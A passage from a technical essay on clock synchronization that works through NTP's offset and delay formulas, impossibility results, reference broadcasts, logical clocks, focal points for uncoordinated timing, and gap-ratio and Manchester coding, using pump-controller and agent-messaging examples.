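NTP reads a remote clock with one request and one reply. Machine A notes the time $T_1$ on its own clock as it sends the request. Machine B notes $T_2$ on its clock when the request arrives and $T_3$ when it sends the reply, and includes both times in the reply. A notes $T_4$ when the reply arrives. It then calculates B's offset relative to A, called $\theta$, and the round-trip delay $\delta$:

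$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)\right], \qquad \delta = (T_4 - T_1) - (T_3 - T_2).$$

To see why this works, let $o$ be the true offset, and suppose the request takes $d_{\text{out}}$ and the reply takes $d_{\text{back}}$. Ignoring drift during the exchange, $T_2 - T_1$ equals $o + d_{\text{out}}$, and $T_3 - T_4$ equals $o - d_{\text{back}}$. Therefore

$$\theta = o + \frac{d_{\text{out}} - d_{\text{back}}}{2}.$$

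If the two delays are equal, they cancel and $\theta$ is the true offset. The time B spends between receiving the request and answering it has no effect, because B records both moments. But a very slow answer gives the clocks time to drift. Mills and colleagues give the example of a 64-second exchange between clocks whose speeds differ by 100 ppm. If the messages take almost no time to travel, the calculated delay is *minus* 6.4 milliseconds.

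Unequal delays cause a more serious error. Suppose A and B have identical clocks, the request takes 80 milliseconds, and the reply takes 20. A sends at 0, B receives at 80 and replies at 90, and A receives the reply at 110. Then

$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(80 - 0) + (90 - 110)\right] = 30 \text{ ms}, \qquad \delta = 110 - 10 = 100 \text{ ms}.$$

The round-trip delay is right, but the offset is wrong. If A trusts the offset and moves its clock forward by 30 milliseconds, the clocks no longer agree. Repeating the exchange then gives an offset of exactly zero, which appears to confirm the correction, because the new error in A's clock cancels the error in the method.

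More gradual corrections lead to the same error. In *Synchronizing clocks in distributed networks*, Xia and Cao analyse two machines that take turns sending each other their clock readings. The receiver adds half the round-trip delay to the reading, to allow for the message's travel time, and then moves its own clock halfway towards the result. Xia and Cao prove that the difference between the clocks converges to half the difference between the delays. In the example above, two clocks that start out identical are 15 milliseconds apart after the first message, 22.5 after the second and 26.25 after the third, approaching 30.

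Differences like this are common on the Internet, though usually smaller. Mani, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *iHorology*, analysed two months of exchanges between a client in Sydney and 462 top-level time servers around the world. The client had an independent, highly accurate time source, so they could measure the delay in each direction separately. Treating the two delays as equal would have produced an error below 1 millisecond in only 40% of the periods when the route didn't change, and errors of hundreds of milliseconds were possible. Most of the servers were far from Sydney. The asymmetry was roughly the same proportion of the round trip at all distances, so a machine close to its server should have much smaller errors.

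### What more messages cannot reveal

Freris and colleagues proved that no calculation, however clever, and no exchange of messages, however long, can separate the offset from the delays. They assumed perfectly accurate timestamps, constant clock speeds and delays that never change. They also allowed the machines to exchange any number of messages containing everything they know, including a full log of earlier messages. Real networks are harder in every respect, so the impossibility applies to them too.

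The proof is short. Take A's clock as the standard and let B's clock read $at + b$. A message that leaves when A's clock reads $s$ arrives when B's clock reads

$$r = a(s + d_{\text{out}}) + b = a s + (b + a\,d_{\text{out}}).$$

In the other direction, a message that leaves when B's clock reads $s'$ arrives when A's clock reads $r'$, where

$$s' = a r' + (b - a\,d_{\text{back}}).$$

Both equations describe straight lines with slope $a$. Two messages in the same direction give two points on a line, and therefore the slope:

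$$a = \frac{r_2 - r_1}{s_2 - s_1}.$$

So the machines can find the skew exactly, even if all the messages go one way. With the slope known, one message in each direction gives the two constants

$$P = b + a\,d_{\text{out}} \quad\text{and}\quad Q = b - a\,d_{\text{back}}.$$

The round-trip delay follows from $P - Q$, which is $a$ times the sum of the delays. But $P$ and $Q$ provide only two equations for the three unknowns $b$, $d_{\text{out}}$ and $d_{\text{back}}$, and every further message gives $P$ or $Q$ again. Freris and colleagues make the same argument with a matrix that has one row per message and four columns for the unknowns. One column is always the difference between two others, so the matrix's rank can't exceed three, however many messages are sent.

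In the 80/20 example, all of the following situations produce exactly the same four timestamps (0, 80, 90 and 110):

| B's clock is ahead of A's by | Request takes | Reply takes |
|---|---|---|
| −20 ms | 100 ms | 0 ms |
| 0 ms | 80 ms | 20 ms |
| 30 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| 80 ms | 0 ms | 100 ms |

The first and last rows are the extremes, because a message can't arrive before it leaves. The true offset lies between them, in an interval as wide as the round-trip delay. NTP picks the midpoint, which minimizes the largest possible error, at half that delay.

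To do better, the machines need information that the timestamps don't contain. It is enough to know that the two delays are equal, as NTP assumes, or to know one of the delays or how one depends on the other. For example, if an engineer knows that a filter on the outgoing line always makes the request take 60 milliseconds longer than the reply, A can subtract 30 milliseconds from its result to get the correct offset. With more machines, the extra messages can narrow the range of possible offsets, but $n$ clocks still leave $n-1$ offsets undetermined, even if every machine exchanges messages with every other.

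### Predicting the receiver's clock

The theorem is less of a problem for timing signals than it looks, because most of them don't depend on $b$ alone. In every row of the table above, a message that leaves when A's clock reads $s$ arrives when B's clock reads $s + 80$. If the true offset is larger than A supposes, the true delay is smaller by the same amount, and the two errors cancel. In general, the arrival reading is $as + P$, and the machines can determine both $a$ and $P$. Freris and colleagues conclude that the sender can predict exactly what the receiver's clock will read when a message arrives.

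Consider the house with two pumps again, where pulses in the first half of each minute refer to pump A. The panel's clock was 5 seconds ahead and 1% fast, and the delay was 0.3 seconds. Suppose the controller sends test messages at 0 and 10 seconds past noon, and the panel replies that they arrived at 5.303 and 15.403 by its own clock. The skew is then 10.1/10 = 1.01, and $P$ is 5.303. To make a pulse arrive when the panel's clock reads 20, well inside the first half-minute, the controller sends it at

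$$\frac{20 - 5.303}{1.01} \approx 14.55 \text{ seconds past noon.}$$

The controller still doesn't know how much of the 5.303 is offset and how much is delay, and it doesn't need to.

The panel can also use the same equation in reverse, without sending a reply, to work out when a pulse left by the controller's clock. If each test message states when it left, the panel can calculate $a$ and $P$ itself. The pulse that caused the earlier trouble arrived when the panel's clock read about 31.563. The panel can calculate that the pulse left at (31.563 − 5.303)/1.01 = 26 seconds past noon by the controller's clock, so the pulse refers to pump A.

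One machine can read another's timing if the delays stay constant and a few messages state the time. The offset between their clocks matters when the machines compare events that happen separately at each end. If the controller and the panel each had a valve, and both had to open at the same instant, the machines could not rule out an error of up to half the round-trip time, however many messages they exchanged. They would have the same trouble telling whether a sensor in the cellar or one upstairs had tripped first.

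### When the delays vary

Real delays change from one message to the next, but the machines may know roughly how long a message can take. Lundelius (1984), in *Synchronizing Clocks in a Distributed System*, her master's thesis at MIT, worked out how much such knowledge can guarantee. She assumed that the clocks run at exactly the right speed, that no machine fails, and that every delay falls within a known range of width $u$. Even then, no method can guarantee to bring $n$ clocks closer together than

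$$u\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

For two clocks this is $u/2$. The result is usually credited to Lundelius and her supervisor Nancy Lynch, who published it in an article the same year.

The proof uses a technique called shifting. Suppose delays can be anywhere from 20 to 80 milliseconds, so $u$ is 60. In one possible history, all messages from A to B take 80 milliseconds and all messages from B to A take 20. In a second history, everything B does happens 60 milliseconds earlier, and B's clock is 60 milliseconds further ahead to match. Messages to B now take 20 milliseconds and messages from B take 80, still within the allowed range. Every message leaves and arrives at the same clock readings as before, so neither machine can tell the two histories apart, and any method will make the same corrections in both. But because B's clock is 60 milliseconds further ahead in the second history,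 the final difference between the clocks also changes by 60 milliseconds, so the clocks must be at least 30 milliseconds apart in at least one of the histories.

Lundelius also gave a simple method that achieves the bound. Each machine sends its clock reading to the others. Each receiver adds the midpoint of the delay range (here 50 milliseconds) to the reading and subtracts its own clock's time. It then averages these differences, counting its own as zero, and adjusts its clock by the average. With two machines, each adjusts its clock by half the estimated difference.

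Adding machines makes the guarantee weaker. With delays that vary by 60 milliseconds, the best guarantee is 30 milliseconds for two clocks, 40 for three and 54 for ten. These figures assume that every machine can message every other directly. If messages must pass along a chain of machines, the error also grows with the chain's length. *Tight Bounds for Clock Synchronization* (Lenzen, Locher and Wattenhofer, 2010) cites a lower bound of half the delay uncertainty multiplied by the number of links between the two most distant machines. For two machines with one link, this is again $u/2$.

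These guarantees cover the worst case, which can be far from typical. *Probabilistic clock synchronization* reports an experiment in which the shortest delay was 4.22 milliseconds and 95% of delays were under 5.2 milliseconds, but the longest was 93.17 milliseconds. A guarantee that covers all of these messages has to allow for the longest delay, which is about eighteen times the 5.2 milliseconds that was enough for 95% of them. Many networks have no known maximum delay, so the formula can't give a guarantee for them.

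Cristian, in *Probabilistic clock synchronization*, got around this by giving up certainty. A machine keeps asking for the time until a reply comes back quickly enough, and ignores the slow ones. If neither message can take less than $m$, the error in the offset is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2} - m.$$

With a minimum of 20 milliseconds each way, a round trip of 100 milliseconds leaves an error of up to 30 milliseconds, but a round trip of 44 leaves at most 2. The machine can calculate the maximum error of each reading, and enough attempts make success as likely as required. This doesn't contradict Lundelius's result, because in her worst case the quick reply never comes. The theorem of Freris and colleagues also still applies, because if the route out is always 60 milliseconds slower than the route back, even the quickest round trip includes that difference.

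### Machines that already agree

Agents' software rarely has to work out the time from the agents' own messages, because the machines it runs on usually set their clocks from a public standard. NTP servers get the time from atomic clocks or from satellites such as GPS. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Ubuntu run time services that their devices use by default, according to *BigTime Characterizing Large Time Service Providers* (2026), and the default on an iPhone can't be changed. Two machines that set their clocks this way never need to contact each other, because clocks that follow the same external standard are also synchronized with each other, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington. If each clock is within 10 milliseconds of the standard, the two are within 20 milliseconds of each other.

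How close they actually are depends on the network:

- Mills and colleagues give an accuracy of a few hundred microseconds on a fast local network.
- Mani and colleagues cite an earlier study of Internet servers that found a median error of 2 to 5 milliseconds, though some errors were much larger.
- The SANS Internet Storm Center checked the NTP Pool, a large group of volunteer servers, and found that most were within 10 milliseconds and very few were off by more than 100.
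- chrony.eu's *Blog of activities for pool of time servers* (2026), written by an operator of time servers, estimates that consumer devices are typically within 1 to 10 milliseconds of a nearby top-level server, and up to ten times worse with servers lower in the hierarchy.

Agents' response delays vary far more than this. Even for GPT-5.2, the steadiest of the hosted models discussed earlier, the standard deviation was 210 milliseconds, and a 20-millisecond difference between two clocks adds little to that. In a signal based on gaps, drift is the only clock error that matters, and at 50 ppm it changes a four-second gap by 0.2 milliseconds. Drift would reach 210 milliseconds only in a gap of 70 minutes.

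Agents that ignored these clocks and ran an NTP-style exchange through their own replies would do much worse. Suppose agent A uses GPT-4o and agent B uses GPT-5.2, and each records the time just before its model starts to write a message. The models' writing time then counts as part of the delay. With the average delays from the earlier measurements, the request takes about 8.5 seconds longer than the reply, so the exchange gives a false offset of about 4.2 seconds. Averaging thousands of exchanges would reduce the random variation but not this error. The surrounding software can avoid it by recording the time when the finished message leaves, as close to the network as possible. Mills and colleagues recommend this for NTP, and for the same reason they warn that automatically resending lost packets can make a time reading worse.

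Not all machines keep good time. In *Big time providers tech report*, a discussion on the NTP Pool's forum, one participant says that Windows by default checks the time only every couple of days, and another calls time synchronization on Microsoft's Azure cloud surprisingly bad. These are individual complaints, not measurements. But a clock that runs 50 ppm fast would be 8.6 seconds ahead after two days without correction, more than enough to put a message in the wrong time slot.

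## Shared events as a starting point

Two machines that cannot find the offset between their clocks can still agree on a moment if both detect the same event. Suppose again that the pump controller and the panel each have a valve, and that the valves have to open together. The panel's clock is 5 seconds ahead at noon and runs 1% fast. If each machine opens its valve when its own clock reads 160 seconds past noon, the panel's valve opens about 6.5 seconds before the controller's.

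Suppose the house's mains voltage dips briefly at 100 seconds past noon, and both machines follow the rule "open the valve 60 seconds after a dip". At the dip, the controller's clock reads 100 and the panel's reads 106. The controller opens its valve when its clock reads 160, and the panel opens its valve when its clock reads 166, which is about 159.4 seconds past noon. The valves now open 0.6 seconds apart, although neither machine has reset its clock or received the other's clock reading.

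In general, if an event happens at time $t$, a machine notices it after a delay $d_i$ and then waits $k$ seconds on a clock with skew $a_i$, the machine acts at $t + d_i + k/a_i$. The gap between two machines' actions is

$$(d_1 - d_2) + k\left(\frac{1}{a_1} - \frac{1}{a_2}\right).$$

The clocks' offsets do not appear in this formula, which leaves only the difference between the observation delays plus the drift during the wait. The drift caused the 0.6 seconds in the example, but it would be only 3 milliseconds for clocks whose speeds differ by 50 ppm.

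An event can replace a clock setting under four conditions:

- Both parties observe it. The dip is no use if the panel's power supply smooths it out.
- Both can tell it apart from similar events. If the voltage dips twice and the panel misses the first dip, the panel starts its count late by the whole time between them.
- The difference between their observation delays has a known limit. A long delay does no harm if both parties have it. Thunder can reach two houses a kilometre apart about three seconds apart, which is good enough to start a ten-minute wait but not to separate two-second gaps.
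- Both treat the event as the start, either because of an earlier agreement or because each guesses that the other will. Whether each must also know that the other is doing so is a separate question.

A dip could also solve the panel's earlier problem of finding where a four-gap word begins. If the controller waits one second after a dip and then starts a new word, the panel knows that the next pulse is the first. This works if the two agents observe the dip less than one second apart.

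### Reference broadcasts

In *Fine-Grained Network Time Synchronization using Reference Broadcasts*, Elson, Girod and Estrin (2002) turned this idea into a method for networks of small wireless sensors. They start from the four parts of a message's delay: the time the sender takes to construct the message, the wait for the radio channel to be free, the travel time, and the time the receiver takes to register the message. When one machine sends its clock reading to another, all four parts can distort the result, and the first two are usually the least predictable.

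A radio broadcast leaves the antenna only once, however, so the time spent on constructing it and waiting for the channel is the same for every receiver. Reference broadcast synchronization (RBS) therefore compares the receivers with each other and ignores the sender's clock:

1. A transmitter broadcasts $m$ packets. In the working system each packet carries a sequence number, so that receivers can tell the packets apart, but no time.
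2. Each receiver notes on its own clock when each packet arrives.
3. The receivers exchange these readings.
4. Each receiver works out its offset from another by averaging the differences. If $T_{i,k}$ is receiver $i$'s reading for packet $k$, then

$$\text{Offset}[i,j] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(T_{j,k} - T_{i,k}\right).$$

If receiver $j$'s readings for three packets are 30.2, 29.9 and 29.9 milliseconds ahead of receiver $i$'s, the estimated offset is 30 milliseconds.

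The average is only right if the clocks run at the same speed. When they don't, the differences grow or shrink over time, so Elson and colleagues fit a straight line through them. The slope gives the relative speed, and the line's starting value gives the initial offset. They discard readings more than a few minutes old because temperature, voltage and ageing parts all change a clock's speed (Karthik and Blum, 2020, *Recent Advances in Clock Synchronization for Packet-Switched Networks*).

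The remaining error comes mostly from the receivers. Elson and colleagues compared when pairs of receivers, each a sensor the size of a postage stamp, registered the same packet. Over 1,478 comparisons, the difference had a standard deviation of 11.1 microseconds and never exceeded 53.4. In a simulation based on these figures, averaging 30 broadcasts reduced the error between two receivers to 1.6 microseconds.

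They also compared RBS with NTP on two handheld computers in a wireless network. Both computers had to emit an electrical pulse at the same moment, and a separate instrument measured how far apart the pulses were. Each condition had 300 trials.

| Network traffic | Mean error with RBS | Mean error with NTP |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 6.29 µs | 51.18 µs |
| Heavy | 8.44 µs | 1,542 µs |

Heavy traffic makes NTP less accurate because the wait for the channel can be much longer in one direction than in the other, and NTP cannot detect the difference. Traffic has little effect on RBS, because RBS doesn't depend on when the packet leaves. When the operating system recorded arrival times as soon as packets came in, the mean error of RBS fell to 1.85 microseconds, close to the 1-microsecond resolution of the computers' clocks.

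The shared event can also come after what the machines want to time. Sensors that sleep to save power can let their clocks drift, note the reading when something happens, then exchange broadcasts and calculate back to that moment. In a test that extended the fitted line beyond the broadcasts, the estimate was off by 7.4 microseconds after a minute without one.

Two machines also don't need to have observed the same event if a third machine shares an event with each of them. In an example from Elson and colleagues, receiver 1 detects something 2 seconds after broadcast A, and receiver 7 detects something 4 seconds before broadcast B. Neither receiver heard both broadcasts, but receiver 4 did, and it knows that A came 10 seconds after B. The first detection therefore came 2 + 10 + 4 = 16 seconds after the second. The error grows slowly with each extra link. The measured mean error across four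 links was 3.68 microseconds, twice the error for one.

For agents, the most useful property of RBS is that the sender's delay doesn't affect the timing. A message that took a model 450 seconds to write works as well as one that took two seconds, because the model finishes writing before any copy is sent. The receiving software has to record the arrival time, since a model that sees the message only at its next call would include the wait for that call. RBS also needs a physical broadcast, but agents on ordinary servers usually receive separate copies of a message over separate connections, and these copies can take different times to arrive.

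### What the receivers cannot find out

Freris and colleagues worked out what this difference costs. As in their analysis of two-way messages, they assume constant delays and perfect readings. Suppose a sender broadcasts at an unknown time $s$. Take receiver $i$'s clock as the standard, and let receiver $j$'s clock have skew $a$ and offset $b$. Their readings are

$$r_i = s + d_i, \qquad r_j = a(s + d_j) + b.$$

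Two broadcasts are enough to find the skew, because it is the ratio of the intervals that the receivers measure:

$$a = \frac{r_{j,2} - r_{j,1}}{r_{i,2} - r_{i,1}}.$$

So the receivers can compare the speeds of their clocks without knowing when anyone sent anything. For the offset, they can eliminate $s$ and get

$$r_j - a\,r_i = b + a(d_j - d_i).$$

The left side is known, but the right side combines the offset with the difference between the delays, and every further broadcast gives the same number. If $j$'s reading is always 30 milliseconds ahead of $i$'s, $j$'s clock may be 30 milliseconds ahead, or the clocks may agree and $j$'s copy may take 30 milliseconds longer to arrive.

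Receivers that don't know the sending times can't even confine the offset to an interval, which two machines can do if they timestamp their messages when they send them. For example, the readings above would also fit a clock that is an hour ahead and a copy to $i$ that took nearly an hour longer. Freris and colleagues proved that the range of possible offsets is unbounded, and that the receivers can't work out round-trip delays either.

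RBS gets around this by assuming that the delays are equal. That is safe over a short radio link, because radio waves travel a foot in about a nanosecond, but over the Internet the delays may differ by many milliseconds. Two machines that only need to start together can do so without knowing the offset. If the copies arrive 30 milliseconds apart, the machines start 30 milliseconds apart, which hardly matters for a code with gaps of two and four seconds. It would matter a great deal for the acoustic sensors for which people used RBS, where one audio sample lasts about 21 microseconds.

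### Counting events

Parties can also share a reference without measuring time. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines the order of events without using physical clocks. Event A happened before event B if both occur in the same process and A comes first, if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to B. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means that neither could have influenced the other.

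Each process keeps a counter, called its logical clock. It increases the counter between any two of its own events and includes the counter's value in every message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets its counter to a value greater than the one in the message and no lower than the counter's current value.

Suppose the house has three processes: the controller, the panel, and a gateway that texts the owner.

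| Process | Event | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The low float switch trips | 1 |
| Controller | Sends "water rising" to the panel | 2 |
| Panel | Someone presses the test button | 1 |
| Panel | Receives "water rising" | 3 |
| Panel | Sends an alert to the gateway | 4 |
| Gateway | Runs its daily self-check | 1 |
| Gateway | Receives the alert | 5 |

The panel's counter was at 1 when the message arrived with a value of 2, so the panel moved it to 3. Along the chain from the float switch to the gateway, the counters rise from 1 to 5, as they must. But a lower number doesn't always mean an earlier event. The self-check is numbered 1 and the controller's message is numbered 2, yet the two are concurrent, and the self-check may have run an hour after the controller sent its message. If the processes need one agreed list, they can sort all events by number and break ties by a fixed ranking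 of the processes. The list never contradicts the chains of influence, but its order for concurrent events is arbitrary.

The panel's counter does not show whether a millisecond or a day passed between 3 and 4. Lamport illustrated this with two diagrams of the same events, spaced differently, and observed that without physical clocks there is no way to tell which is the better picture. For the same reason, a process cannot distinguish a failed partner from one that is only pausing. In a timing code, a long silence may be a symbol, and a receiver with only a counter cannot read it.

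A counter also doesn't track events outside the system. In another of Lamport's examples, someone enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The second request can get the lower number because the computers exchanged no message recording the call. Similarly, the counters don't reflect an outside event such as a voltage dip until some process records it and includes it in a message.

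### Rounds as a common count

In many multi-agent systems, a program called an orchestrator decides which agent runs next. It calls every agent once per round and passes along the messages so far. If it includes the round number in each call, all the agents have the same count. An agent that the orchestrator skips for a while, or that joins late, gets the current number at its next call.

Suppose a scheduler runs the pump controller and the panel in this way. The controller sends pulses in rounds 60, 62 and 66, so the gaps of two and four rounds make the same code as before, with rounds in place of seconds. The panel can use the shared round count both to measure these gaps and to find where a word starts. If every word starts in a round whose number is a multiple of 20, a panel switched on in round 57 can calculate that the next word starts in round 60.

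The count does not measure durations, though. A round lasts at least as long as its slowest model call, which can take several minutes. A slow round does not disturb the pump's code, because it stretches the signal and the reference clock equally. But the agents can't use the count to open a valve after 60 seconds, or to judge whether a share price is out of date. The rounds must also continue whether or not a pulse occurs. If the scheduler started a round only when the controller had a pulse to send, every gap between pulses would be one round long, as it was when the panel tried to time the pulses by counting them.

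Engineers use the same principle to make distributed programs predictable. Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2025), in *Timetide*, present a programming language for machines that share logical ticks instead of synchronized clocks. At every tick of its own counter, a machine takes one unit of data from each incoming link and puts one on each outgoing link. Each link has a fixed delay $\lambda$, counted in ticks. If machine $i$ sends when its counter reads $\theta_i$, machine $j$ receives when its own counter reads

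$$\theta_j = \theta_i + \lambda_{i \to j}.$$

A tick can take any amount of physical time, and the machines do not have to reach the same tick at the same instant. The bittide protocol is one way to maintain the fixed delays. In it, each machine monitors the rate at which it communicates with its neighbours.

Kenwright and colleagues illustrate the language with a stock exchange. Traders start a task every 6 ticks and take 3 ticks to finish it, while the exchange starts one every 10 ticks and takes 7. Orders take 5 ticks to reach the exchange, and replies take 7. Suppose a trader starts work at tick 6:

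- The order leaves at tick 9 and arrives at the exchange's tick 14.
- The exchange reads it at tick 20, when its next task starts, and replies at tick 27.
- The reply arrives at the trader's tick 34, and the trader reads it at tick 36.

The sequence is the same on every run, however fast the machines are. If all traders have the same delay in ticks, a trader gains nothing from a faster connection. But the guarantee holds only while every machine keeps supplying data. If each tick waits for data from neighbouring machines, one stalled machine soon holds up the rest, much as one slow agent holds up an orchestrator's round.

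### Choosing an event without an agreement

So far, somebody has always decided in advance which event counts, by writing a rule about voltage dips, a broadcast protocol or a round number. Two parties who have never been in contact have no such rule, but they may still make the same choice if one option stands out. People who have to meet in a town tomorrow and can't contact each other are more likely to try noon than 11:43, because each expects the other to think of noon. The economist Thomas Schelling described such choices, now known as focal points or Schelling points, in 1960. Seto (2025) summarizes the idea in *Hybrid Strategy for Coordinated Interstellar Signaling*, writing that an option can stand out because it is symmetrical, unique or conspicuous.

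Astronomers have applied this idea to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). A civilization that wanted to be found would presumably know that nobody can watch every star all the time. It could make the search easier by transmitting when it sees a conspicuous event that others can see too, such as a supernova. In an interview with GeekWire, James Davenport, an astronomer at the University of Washington, compared this to the game Marco Polo, with the supernova as the shout that everyone answers.

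Suppose a civilization near some star transmits as soon as it sees the supernova. The supernova's light has to reach the star, and the signal then has to reach Earth. The signal therefore arrives later than the supernova's own light by

$$\frac{(\text{supernova to star}) + (\text{star to Earth}) - (\text{supernova to Earth})}{c},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. All the stars with the same delay lie on an ellipsoid, with Earth at one focus and the supernova at the other. For a very distant supernova, the delay in years is close to $r(1-\cos\theta)$, where $r$ is the star's distance in light-years and $\theta$ is the angle between the star and the supernova in the sky. The light of SN 1987A, a supernova about 168,000 light-years away, reached Earth in February 1987, as *SETI searches for alien signals synchronized with supernova 1987A* recounts. A star 80 light-years away and 60 degrees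 from it has a delay of 40 years, so astronomers should watch that star in 2027.

The receivers in the analysis by Freris and colleagues couldn't separate the offset from the delays, but astronomers can calculate the delays from measured distances. The precision of those measurements limits the method. Centauri Dreams' *Reducing the Search Space with the SETI Ellipsoid* (2023) reports distance errors of under 10% for stars within several thousand parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). A 10% error in the distance to the example star would shift the date by four years.

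Two agents that choose the same event could still disagree about when to start counting. In an earlier version of Seto's scheme, civilizations along a line through the galaxy time their signals by the point on the line closest to the event. The count could naturally start either when the event happens or when its light reaches that point. If it started when the event happens, astronomers would have to predict the event, because they would need to look for the signals before seeing it. With a voltage dip, the machines would face a similar but smaller ambiguity, since they could count from when the voltage falls or when it recovers.

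### Events that stand out equally

The sky contains many conspicuous events, so the two parties might choose different ones. If ten are equally conspicuous and each party picks one at random, they agree one time in ten. Agreement becomes easier even if the events differ only a little. If one of the ten attracts 70% of choices and the others share the rest equally, two independent choices match about half the time, because $0.7^2 + 9 \times (0.3/9)^2 \approx 0.5$. If each party instead picks the event it thinks the other is most likely to pick, both should choose the favourite. This fails only if there is no favourite, or if the two parties have different ones.

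In astronomy, the more serious problem seems to be that two agents could sensibly choose different events, depending on whether they look for the oldest, the brightest or the rarest. According to Seto, the oldest reliably recorded supernova outside our galaxy is SN 1885A, and the brightest is SN 1987A. The gamma-ray burst GRB 221009A delivered about 40 times as much energy per unit area as the next burst on his list, and such an event may be visible from the Sun only once in 10,000 years. *Recurrent supernovae as time markers in interstellar communication*, a 1981 article, also considered supernovae that explode a second time.

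Seto's own proposals have also changed. Between 2019 and 2024 he suggested future mergers of neutron stars, then six historical supernovae, and then the regular close passes of the star S2 around the black hole at the centre of the galaxy. In 2025 he proposed combining the galactic centre, as the reference for place, with a distant burst, as the reference for time, and he considers GRB 221009A particularly promising. Practical difficulties such as uncertain distances explain most of these changes, but he concedes that the choice of S2 was fairly arbitrary, because many stars orbit the same black hole. He found four reasonable answers in six years, so a civilization with other instruments and records could well prefer a different one. Observation can't yet settle the matter, because nobody has definitely detected a signal, and that would also be true if there were no senders.

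The objection is weaker when only one party has to choose correctly. A sender must commit to one event, but a receiver with good records can try every plausible event. Seto suggests using many bursts in parallel, which would cover more of the sky within a civilization's lifetime but would mean including less conspicuous ones. Trying more events also produces more false matches. If each wrong starting point has a 1% chance of producing something that looks like a signal, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% with ten wrong starting points and 63% with a hundred.

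Trying every candidate doesn't help two parties who must act at the same time. If the controller and the panel had no rule for choosing among ten similar dips, and each picked one at random, their valves would open together only one time in ten. Recording all ten dips would not improve the odds, because each valve opens only once.

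## Relative delays and self-clocking signals

Two machines can use a shared event, such as a voltage dip, as a starting point, but someone has to choose the event and both machines have to detect it. A signal encoded in the gaps between pulses depends less on outside events because the pulses can provide most of the timing reference.

### What cancels and what doesn't

Subtracting one clock reading from another removed the offset and any constant delay from the panel's measurements, and left the skew $a$. A third pulse removes the skew as well. Dividing the second measured gap by the first gives

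$$\frac{R_3 - R_2}{R_2 - R_1} = \frac{a\,[(s_3 - s_2) + (d_3 - d_2)]}{a\,[(s_2 - s_1) + (d_2 - d_1)]},$$

and $a$ cancels. If the delays are constant, the result is exactly the ratio of the gaps that the sender left.

In the original pump example, the controller left gaps of 2 and 4 seconds, and the panel measured 2.020 and 4.242 seconds, a ratio of 2.1 instead of 2. The 1% error in the panel's clock cancels out of the ratio. The remaining error comes from the third pulse, which took 0.2 seconds longer to arrive than the second and so lengthened the second gap from 4 to 4.2 seconds (4.2/2 = 2.1).

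Suppose the controller now starts every message with a two-second gap as a standard, and the panel counts any later gap over 1.5 times the standard as long. With the fixed three-second threshold, the panel's clock could be at most 25% slow or 50% fast. With the relative threshold, it can run at any constant speed. Even a count of a model's output tokens could serve as the clock, if the software around the model kept the count. At 0.02 seconds per token, gaps of two and four seconds measure 100 and 200 tokens, and at 0.1 seconds per token they measure 20 and 40, so the ratio is 2 in both cases.

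Jitter does not cancel, however, and the panel still needs a way to measure intervals that does not depend on the pulses. This measure must also run at the same rate from one gap to the next. If the panel counts tokens and a busy server halves its token rate after the first gap, the panel will count 100 tokens in the first gap and 50 in a second gap of equal length.

### The error in an interval

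Suppose each pulse arrives at its expected time plus an independent random error $n_i$, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in a gap is then $n_2 - n_1$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, as in the earlier estimates for hosted models. If $\sigma$ is 0.4 seconds, this is 0.57 seconds. The pump's code fails when an error of more than one second pushes a gap across the threshold, which happens to about 3.9% of gaps.

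Using a ratio makes this worse. To decide whether a gap is long, the panel compares it with 1.5 times the standard gap, so the errors in both gaps count. The middle pulse belongs to both, and the combined error is

$$(n_3 - n_2) - 1.5\,(n_2 - n_1) = n_3 - 2.5\,n_2 + 1.5\,n_1.$$

Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 6.25 + 2.25}\;\sigma \approx 3.1\sigma$ and the margin is still one second, so the panel now misreads about one gap in five.

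A longer standard removes most of this error. If the controller sends eight two-second gaps in a row, the panel can divide the time from the first pulse to the last by eight. Only the errors of the first and last pulses affect this average, so its error is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/8$.

| The panel compares each gap with | Typical error, for σ = 0.4 s | Gaps misread |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed threshold, using an accurate clock | 0.57 s | 3.9% |
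| 1.5 × one standard gap | 1.23 s | 21% |
| 1.5 × the average of eight standard gaps | 0.63 s | 5.5% |

For sixteen seconds of preparation, a panel with a clock of unknown speed does nearly as well as one with an accurate clock.

### Manchester coding

Wires that carry bits have the same problem. The simplest code holds the voltage high for a 1 and low for a 0, for an equal time per bit, and the receiver samples the voltage in the middle of each bit. If the receiver's clock runs 5% fast, each sample comes slightly earlier in its bit than the last, and the eleventh falls on the boundary between the tenth and eleventh bits. The receiver then reads one bit twice and stays one bit behind. During a long run of identical bits, the voltage doesn't change, so the receiver can't detect the mistake.

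Manchester coding prevents this by changing the voltage in the middle of every bit. Engineers at the University of Manchester developed it for storing data on magnetic drums, and early Ethernet used it too. In the Ethernet convention, a 1 is low then high, and a 0 is high then low. The bits 10011 become:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | low, high | high, low | high, low | low, high | low, high |

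When two consecutive bits are equal, the voltage also has to change at the boundary between them to get back to its starting level. Those changes carry no data, so the receiver has to ignore them.

Suppose each bit lasts 100 nanoseconds, the receiver's clock runs 5% fast, and the receiver knows that the first change comes mid-bit. It ignores any change that comes less than 75 nanoseconds after the latest mid-bit change. The first change after that is the next mid-bit change, and its direction gives the bit.

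| Receiver's clock (ns) | Voltage goes | Time since last mid-bit change (ns) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5 | up | – | 1 |
| 157.5 | down | 105 | 0 |
| 210.0 | up | 52.5 | ignore |
| 262.5 | down | 105 | 0 |
| 367.5 | up | 105 | 1 |
| 420.0 | down | 52.5 | ignore |
| 472.5 | up | 105 | 1 |

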